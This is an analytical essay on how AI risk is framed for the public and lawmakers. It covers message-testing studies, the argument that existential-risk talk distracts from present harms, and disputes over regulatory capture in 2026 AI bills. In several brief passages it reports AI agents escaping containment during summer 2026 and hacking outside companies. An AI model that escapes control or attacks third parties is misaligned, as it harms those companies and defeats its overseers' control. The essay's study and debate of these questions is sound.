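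The top result for environmental harm also fits poorly with the idea that people respond only to what feels close. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Australians aware of AI's environmental costs*, Australians knew that AI used a lot of electricity and water but largely saw these effects as distant and abstract. Many had never thought about the data centres behind a chatbot, though one participant said the connection seemed "very obvious" on reflection. The British participants had read about the harm before they answered, which may have made it feel closer. If so, how distant a harm feels depends partly on how it is presented, and a good description might make loss of control feel closer too.

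An earlier experiment supports that possibility. Researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim and others used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more after those about a single victim, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, the only story about a hypothetical future event.

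That result shows that a future event doesn't have to be abstract. It can hold people's attention if they can picture the person it happens to. But the experiment measured concern rather than action, and none of its stories was about loss of control. A story in which AI agents lock a hospital out of its own systems would be a closer test, because it could include a named patient and a date.

### Why warnings of extinction might fail

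Trippenbach and colleagues propose three causes. The first comes from terror management theory, according to which people defend themselves against reminders of death by minimising or rejecting them. The researchers suggest that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention and then provoke this defence.

Their own results don't fit this explanation well. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet messages about them did better than those about existential risk. Messages about children did better still, although people in the focus groups kept bringing up the suicides of two teenagers who had used chatbots. There is also evidence against the theory itself. When 21 laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments for the Many Labs 4 project (2022), they did not find the expected effect of thinking about death.

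The second proposed cause is that people underestimate exponential growth. An ability that doubles every six months grows sixteenfold in two years, but someone who expects the first six months' gain to repeat each half-year will predict only a fivefold increase. They would therefore think a dangerous system was much further off than it was. This could explain why short timelines sound unrealistic. It explains the ranking of messages less well, because anyone who underestimates AI progress should also underestimate how soon AI will replace workers, yet the message about jobs ranked first.

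A lack of personal reference is a more convincing explanation. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover, whereas most adults have had a job and many have children. Trippenbach and colleagues address an obvious counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected opinion on nuclear war even though no full nuclear war had taken place. They point out that viewers knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. By this reasoning, people could relate later warnings to the Hugging Face breach, though an attack on a company's servers is much harder to relate to than a ruined city.

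Still, the original research on personal reference was about memory, and people can remember a message without acting on it. In the British trial, concern for others, anger and the sense that a harm was happening now all helped move people to act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People need someone to blame to feel angry, which might help explain why a company that raises electricity bills provokes more anger than an AI system that nobody has built yet.

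Another possible cause is powerlessness. The LessWrong post credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that a story in which everyone dies has no one to rescue and no role for the reader. They did not propose this, but it is plausible. The post compares the largest protest by the campaign group PauseAI, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes less effort than attending a march, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But the residents also had a particular decision to influence and officials who could make it, which people who fear extinction do not.

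Bringing AI closer to daily life may not be enough either. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation, and counted signatures on real petitions. People knew little about these topics and pessimism was widespread, yet the issue had not become politically polarising. Making it more political reduced its potential to mobilise people. The study focused on work and the economy, the theme that did best in the American message test.

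### What the tests can't settle

Neither message test changed only how distant the danger was. The messages about jobs and extinction also described harms that differ in how likely they are, whom they affect and how familiar they are, so it's impossible to tell which difference mattered. A direct test would give everyone the same example of loss of control, such as AI agents disabling a bank's systems, and change only whether experts expected it in two years or twenty. Other groups could read versions with a different probability or a different victim. The existing tests also used extinction as the danger, and people may respond differently to a loss of control that kills nobody.

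The researchers wanted their work to help campaigns. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and one of their colleagues works for the campaign agency Blue State. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors finance such projects, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Trippenbach and colleagues had no obvious wish to see the extinction message come last, since they accept that AI could cause extinction. But they already favoured talking about everyday harms, and they chose the wording of every message.

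The weakest part of their argument is the explanation of psychological causes. They acknowledge that they inferred the three causes from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that these apply to AI. The evidence about trends is no stronger. They describe concern about loss of control as steady at around 60%, while the LessWrong post cites the same Seismic survey as showing a fall from 67% to 36% in two years.

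The American test measured only what people found compelling. The British test is better evidence because it used a real petition, but signing a petition takes seconds, and Social Change Lab noted that messages that work in an experiment might fail in an actual campaign. Both tests predate the incidents and public warnings of July to September 2026, which might have made loss of control feel less remote.

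Campaigners who follow the tests and focus on jobs or children may draw no attention to loss of control at all. Trippenbach and colleagues hope the resulting laws would still help, because pre-release testing, independent audits and liability rules could apply to many dangers. But they admit that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. A law on children's chatbots would not require a developer to check whether an agent can escape from a test environment.

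### Direct warnings to British lawmakers

ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's campaign group, took the opposite approach with British politicians. Its staff asked for meetings, explained the risk of extinction openly, and invited each politician to support a public statement. The statement cites warnings about extinction from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads, and supporters call on the government to introduce the binding rules it promised for the most powerful systems. In May 2025 Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the briefings, wrote that she had met more than 70 parliamentarians and that very few were up to date on AI.

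More than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties eventually gave their public support, and the LessWrong post credits a team of three with persuading them. The post's author argues against leading with extinction in public campaigns but calls this work critical. The parliamentarians' support is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with a message about extinction, unless politicians are very different from most people.

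The setting probably made a difference, because a politician in a briefing can object and hear an answer, while a reader in a message test sees only a sentence or two and has no one to question. Someone whose job includes national security is also less likely to see the danger as somebody else's concern. The request was also specific, so anyone who left the meeting frightened had something they could do.

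ControlAI did not run an experiment, however, and no comparison group heard a briefing about jobs or fraud instead. Politicians who agree to a meeting about AI may already be worried, and the names of respected scientists may have persuaded some of them more than the prospect of extinction did. A hundred supporters is also a small minority in a Parliament with well over a thousand members across its two houses.

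Their success does suggest that a message can fail with the public and still reach the policy agenda, where a few dozen people can keep a subject under discussion by asking questions and requesting debates. Passing a law takes far more votes, and by December 2026 ministers had still not introduced the binding rules that the parliamentarians had asked for.

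## Does talk of loss of control draw attention away from present harms?

British parliamentarians who attended ControlAI's briefings could not spend that time on hiring software that discriminates or chatbots that leak personal data. Many critics think the victims of such problems lose out when politicians turn to existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Critics usually make this "distraction argument" about extinction, but it also applies to loss of control, which is one possible route to extinction and competes for the same officials, researchers and grants.

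### The argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles, interviews and blog posts. In their version, talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, turns public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to focus on AI that doesn't exist yet. If it has these effects, it distracts from real harms. But this version leaves out the idea that makes the argument plausible, which is that attention is scarce. A stronger version would be:

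1. Governments, funders and newsrooms have limited time, money and expert staff for AI.
2. Existential risk gets more of these than the evidence justifies, because it is vivid and because it makes the people who build AI seem important.
3. Much of that time, money and expertise would otherwise go to harms that AI already causes.
4. Measures against existential risk do little for the victims of those harms.

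Conclusion: talk of existential risk leaves present victims with less money, expertise and legal protection.

Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited. Whether existential risk gets too much of it depends on how likely a catastrophe is, so people who disagree about that will disagree about both. The claim that this attention would otherwise go to present harms is easier to check, and it could be false. For example, an official who now reads about AI takeovers might previously have worked on rural broadband rather than on the present harms of AI.

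The argument doesn't require anyone to be insincere, since a company head could honestly fear extinction and still take up a minister's only free hour. Blake Richards and three colleagues wrote in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023 that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focused on one issue. The people giving the cues may also be safe from the harms they overlook. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker said that most people in the technology industry needn't worry that a sexist algorithm will keep them from getting a job or a loan.

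### The protests at Bletchley

The argument became prominent in 2023, when *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Hanna and Bender argued in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* that research and policy should focus on how people use the technology to hurt others. That autumn, campaigners used the argument against the British government's summit at Bletchley Park.

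On 30 October 2023, two days before the AI summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International and several trade union confederations. They complained that the event was "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). Their examples of present harms were people being fired by an algorithm, unfairly profiled for a loan, or subjected to biometric surveillance.

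The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group helped to coordinate the letter. Abby Burke, its policy manager for data rights and privacy, said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to "error and bias on a massive scale" (Open Rights Group, *Letter to Rishi Sunak*). She was complaining more about unfair and mistaken decisions than about privacy. Organisers of a rival "People's Summit" put privacy in their headline. The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* (2023) accused the government of ignoring "clear and present dangers" to democracy, privacy and the economy.

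Some critics attended the summit, including seven organisations and five individual experts who signed the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) on its first day. They wrote that a decade of evidence already existed on discrimination, privacy lapses and other harms, and that governments should start by enforcing existing laws. One of the seven, the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, works on extreme risks, so not all the signatories opposed discussing them. On the second day Amba Kak, head of the AI Now Institute, told government leaders and company executives that the "surveillance business model" had caused serious privacy harms and made a few companies dominant (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*).

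The protesters objected to the guest list as much as to the programme, and a broader programme would not have satisfied people who were not invited. But the organisers did respond to criticism of the programme. In PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said that the original proposal was very much about existential risk and biosecurity, and that the government had added misinformation after receiving feedback. The programme then covered a present harm as well as loss of control.

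### The argument in September 2026

Critics made this argument again when company heads called for a slowdown in September 2026. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published on 14 September, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She set aside what the executives really believed, but was suspicious of the timing because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Two days later, Richard Seymour argued in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds worth an enormous investment.

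The timing of the warnings is weak evidence of distraction, because they also followed a summer in which AI agents escaped. Present harms remained part of that autumn's midterm campaign despite the warnings.

Futrelle (2026), another writer on the left, took the opposite view on the same day as Lennard. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* listed the summer's incidents, including Anthropic's admission that its agents had hacked four companies and Meta's that its agents had hacked one. The hacked companies were present victims of AI systems that had got out of control. Critics can still object to speculation about extinction, but they can no longer claim that loss of control has harmed nobody.

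### What 10,800 people thought after reading the headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

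In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

In the test of distraction, participants rated whether AI was capable of causing a harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

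| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
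| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first study they raised it. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

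One result does look like distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which leaves room for a small fall but not a large one. The difference between the two results may not be pure chance, because the second study was the only one with British participants, and each of them rated one immediate harm rather than several.

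The experiments measured people's reactions immediately after they read one set of headlines, and could not show the effect of months of coverage. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could be very worried about all of them. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured worry, whereas the distraction argument is mainly about salience.

They also didn't test how institutions behave. A summit has only so many sessions, a safety institute can hire only so many engineers, and a parliament may have time for one AI bill a year. A minister could read about extinction, stay just as worried about biased hiring software, and still use the year's only AI bill for something else. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

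### What institutions did

A subject's share of hearings can fall without another subject taking time from it, because the total may have grown. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds 20 hearings on AI a year, 16 on present harms and four on loss of control. After a frightening incident, it holds 12 a year on loss of control. If the total stays at 20, hearings on present harms fall to eight. But if the alarm leads the committee to hold 30 hearings, those on present harms rise to 18, even though their share falls from 80% to 60%.

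The most detailed attempt to find such losses, which Swoboda and colleagues rely on, was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about existential risk than to those focused on present harms. The analysis covered policy, web searches, Twitter followers and funding after the warnings of spring 2023, and compared AI with environmentalism.

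The search data were mixed. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually varied), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor influenced both kinds of search, which the author admitted was unrealistic.

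Funding for work on present harms grew. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. But foundations often plan grants months ahead, and these groups might have received even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

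Policymakers did not abandon present harms either. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They conclude that the evidence for distraction is largely missing, though they accept that some trade-offs may exist. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

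Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, has also given up the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he wrote that he had been wrong to support it, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts in Washington, even though they were unwilling to cooperate.

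Critics who still see distraction mostly show that existential risk gained attention, but they also need to show that present harms lost it. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but that by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was talking about extinction. Yet the EU kept its planned rules on hiring and credit when it added rules for the most capable models. The Commission later delayed the hiring and credit rules, but it did so to help business.

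Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They found many speculative claims and little interest in infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They argue that this speculation hinders regulation of present harms. Their review supports their criticism of the research better than their claim about regulation, because it examined papers rather than budgets or laws. One of their political examples is also weak. They credit JD Vance's ties to technology investors with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but Vance had dismissed safety concerns at the Paris summit.

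The best evidence that talk of loss of control draws attention away from present harms is that the International AI Safety Report dropped privacy and three other topics in 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute ruled out work on bias. But the institute turned mainly to misuse, not loss of control.

The summit declarations suggest that talk of loss of control does not draw attention away from present harms. If privacy and loss of control mainly competed with each other, one should have gained space when the other disappeared, but the Paris declaration left out both. Economic growth seems to have competed more strongly with each of them than they did with each other.

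### When present harms crowd out loss of control

Attention to present harms could also distract from loss of control. A politician who passes a narrow law on children's chatbots, or blocks an unpopular data centre, can claim credit with voters for acting on AI, even if they have not dealt with loss of control.

The clearest example is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in spring 2026. It would have banned new data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and prevent it from raising electricity prices. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim criticised the bill for not defining "safe" or "effective". Sanders talked about existential risk at length when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such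 as deepfakes and electricity costs.

Hashim called traditional safety concerns a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. He cited the policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument that environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies and more supporters, so they will usually get their way when the coalition has to choose. A compromise that lowers electricity bills could satisfy most of the coalition's members without setting any rules for dangerous models.

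That outcome is plausible but so far mostly a prediction. The Sanders bill had almost no chance of passing, so it did not waste a real opportunity to legislate on loss of control. A ban on data centres would also slow the development of powerful models, at least in the United States. Hashim himself thought joining the populist movement might be the only way to get any attention for existential risk.

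There is even less evidence on child safety. OpenAI funded a coalition on children's safety, and some member groups left when they learned of the funding. This shows that companies have an interest in the issue, but not that a child-safety law has ever replaced a broader one. Showing that would require finding a legislature that dropped a bill on loss of control because it had already passed one for children.

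### Rules that could serve both

Many of the protesters at Bletchley saw concern about present harms as compatible with concern about loss of control. The communique's signatories called action on present harms "critical groundwork" for dealing with later ones, and asked for independent testing, legal liability and stronger regulators. Some existential risk researchers agreed. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as saying that attention to frontier AI "must not detract" from work on concrete harms such as bias and breaches of privacy.

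The same laws could help with both present harms and loss of control. An incident-reporting office could record a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition as well as an AI agent's escape from its test environment, and liability would give companies a reason to prevent either. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), takes long-term risks seriously but argues for focusing on accountability rather than abstract debates about superintelligence. People who campaign to prevent loss of control could accept much of what it proposes.

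Shared rules don't remove every conflict, though. A test for discrimination in loan decisions doesn't show whether a model deceives its developers, and few people can test for deception. A law that covers only models trained with enormous computing power also wouldn't help someone rejected by a simple hiring program. Newsom vetoed the California bill partly because it focused on the largest models and left out smaller, specialised ones that might be just as harmful. Lawmakers could avoid these gaps by applying reporting and liability rules to all harmful systems and reserving the most expensive tests for the most capable models.

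### What remains of the argument

The claim that warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms has failed its best test. The broader claim that such warnings deprive present victims of money and laws lacks good evidence, and much of the evidence points the other way. A narrower claim holds when the number of places is fixed, as with chapters in a report, seats at a summit or engineers in a small institute. One risk can then gain places only if another loses them, and the people who choose should have to justify what they leave out.

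To settle the rest, researchers would need to measure amounts as well as shares. They could count hearings, grants, specialist staff and enforcement actions on privacy and discrimination for a year before and a year after the surge of September 2026, and compare countries where the warnings received heavy coverage with those where they did not. They could also repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with legislative staff or foundation officers, asking them to divide a fixed budget among AI risks instead of rating each one. If those who had read about extinction gave less to present harms than those who had not, that would provide evidence for the distraction argument, which is now lacking.

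## Who gains from each way of framing AI risk?

In September 2026, Lennard and Seymour suspected that AI companies were warning about catastrophe because it was good for business. The suspicion is reasonable, but regulators, professors and campaigners who try to move a risk up the agenda also usually have budgets, careers or donations that depend on the result.

### What each group stands to gain or lose

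| Group | When loss of control leads | When privacy leads | When economic benefit leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Look powerful and responsible; may face limits on training and release | Lose access to data, unless privacy is a selling point | Win customers, subsidies and lighter rules |
| Investors | Hear that the product is powerful; may wait longer for returns | Face fines and delayed launches | See share prices rise, at least until profits disappoint |
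| Officials | Gain a role in security; risk blame for a disaster or a lost lead | Can use existing laws; annoy companies they want to attract | Can promise jobs and growth before an election |
| Researchers | Grants and jobs for safety specialists | Grants and jobs for specialists in law and data protection | Money for applied work, often from companies |
| Advocacy groups | Support from donors who fear extinction; may sound remote to the public | Victims to represent and laws to enforce | More influence for business groups, less for critics |

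Talking about loss of control helps an AI company attract staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the company in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His account suggests that a reputation for safety has commercial value.

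Investors can see the same warning as good news. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

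Companies that stress economic benefits also pay to promote them. Meta spent $6.4 million in the last two months of 2025 on advertisements that presented data centres as a source of jobs, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. The advertisements ran in eight state capitals and Washington, where lawmakers would see them.

Officials often prefer subjects on which they can deliver something soon. The weekend the September warnings appeared, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on television that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, noted that the House was about to vote instead on who should pay for data centres' power supply. When asked in the House of Lords about a moratorium on superintelligence, a British minister said that leading in AI "will keep us safest of all". By treating growth and safety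 as the same policy, she didn't have to choose between them.

Companies also lose goodwill when they warn about AI risks. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October, Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and regarded them as a political liability. A company that wants government contracts and light regulation takes a risk when it frightens the constituents of the politicians who grant them.

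### The regulatory-capture claim

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was American states' limits on truck weights, which benefited the railways. In 1983 Bruce Yandle described a common type of alliance behind such rules, using the example of bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally when the shops were closed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in 2023, describing safety campaigners as the Baptists and company heads as the bootleggers.

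In the AI version of the argument, a company says that its product could escape human control, which makes the product seem powerful to customers and investors. Alarmed lawmakers then require tests and audits that only large companies can afford, leaving them with fewer competitors.

The last step depends on the cost being roughly the same for every developer. Suppose a testing rule costs each developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $50 million spends 40%. But if the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the startup pays nothing, and no company that has to comply spends more than 4%. A well-designed exemption can remove most of the advantage for large companies.

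If companies were warning about loss of control in order to shape the rules in their favor, they would support specific bills as well as regulation in general. They would want those bills to cover small competitors, or at least oppose exempting them. The warnings would also be profitable, so few people would give up money to make them.

A company with a different selfish aim might want credit for being responsible while taking on as few binding duties as possible. It would then call for regulation in speeches but oppose it when lawmakers wrote a bill.

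### How companies treated actual bills

OpenAI's record looks more like the second strategy. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models. OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI Act, according to documents *Time* obtained in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety measures for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

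Google and Meta also opposed the 2024 bill. Its cost threshold would have exempted nearly every startup, so a company trying to exclude small competitors had little reason to support it. The two companies' opposition therefore doesn't refute the capture theory, but it does show that the largest developers did not support every expensive rule they could afford.

Anthropic asked for changes to the same bill, including less power for the state to act before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers made some of the changes, the company wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed Senate Bill 53, the law that replaced the vetoed bill. That law mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

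OpenAI and Anthropic supported competing bills in Illinois in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill to protect frontier developers from liability even for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. Even if safety warnings were part of a joint industry plan, the industry's two best-known members disagreed about what legislation to ask for.

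OpenAI's proposal for national rules later that spring also prioritized limits on other regulators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal described preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, in far more detail than the methods for measuring danger or the thresholds for action. Preemption takes effect as soon as a law passes, but most of the tests have yet to be invented.

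Congress had its own draft by June, the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would place binding requirements on large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and freeze state AI laws for three years. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The simple version of the capture theory predicts that at least the large companies' associations would welcome it.

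### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

Dario Amodei asked lawmakers for more as 2026 went on. Critics accused him first of asking for too little, and later of asking for rules that would help his company, Anthropic. In January he published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warned of uncontrollable AI, biological attacks and authoritarian takeovers. He thought "powerful AI" might be one or two years away. He wanted lawmakers to address loss of control with transparency laws first, then add binding rules once those laws had produced more evidence.

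Shakeel Hashim complained in Transformer that Amodei's remedies did not match his warnings. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light transparency law, and under Amodei's own forecast, lawmakers would have less than a year to pass stricter ones. Hashim feared that such timid proposals made the warnings easy to dismiss as hype. Kahn (2026) was kinder in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, finding the remedies more worth reading than the warnings.

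Amodei asked for more in June. Alongside his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic published a framework under which governments could block models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only to developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on research and development. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue, so the largest companies could face the largest fines.

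In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft in Congress.

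Both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's let the evaluators certify themselves, so developers could choose the cheapest and least demanding. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and the judge would have to consider the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the judge would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft also overrode state laws on frontier AI and stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did praise its rules on security and on AI that escapes containment.

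Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language and left out ideas that were still too new. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who considers extinction from AI a serious danger, answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company's draft becomes the starting point for negotiation, so its omissions matter. He thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government failing to enforce them against everyone. That fear had some basis, because the administration had taken Anthropic's best models off the market that June.

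The leaked draft is the strongest evidence that Anthropic's commercial interests affected its proposals. The draft seems aimed more at limiting duties than at excluding competitors, because weak audits and a high bar for blocking models would also help startups. Cimino promised to revise the section on state laws.

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation that went much further. It had five elements:

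- developers would have to assess the risks of their models;
- independent auditors would test models and check the developers' work;
- outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's;
- developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build the next one;
- the government could block training or releases in order to control the pace of development.

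He wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, which reversed the approach of the October draft. Mowshowitz (2026) also quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that complying with such a law should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company mainly seeking protection from regulators and courts would not ask for either.

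Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing AI development in general. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei asserted the safety claim without arguing for it. Anthropic's business also depends on this claim, so it needs better evidence than the word of the company's chief executive.

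David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as arguing that large companies could absorb the fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family", but that the costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen responded that safety advocates also worry about small models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

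Whether Sacks is right depends on whom a law would cover. In October he had objected that Anthropic's draft used a threshold of 10^25 operations and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That is a good objection to a threshold based on computing alone. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second needs about 7 million hours to reach 10^25, which costs roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. If the price halves every two years, the same training run would cost $3.5 million after four years, and many startups could afford it. But the financial thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would still exempt those startups.

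Capture could also work without affecting startups, because a law that slows all the leading developers equally helps whoever is first stay there. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) sensibly concludes from this kind of conflict of interest that Trump was wrong to say AI needed no regulation, but that lawmakers shouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

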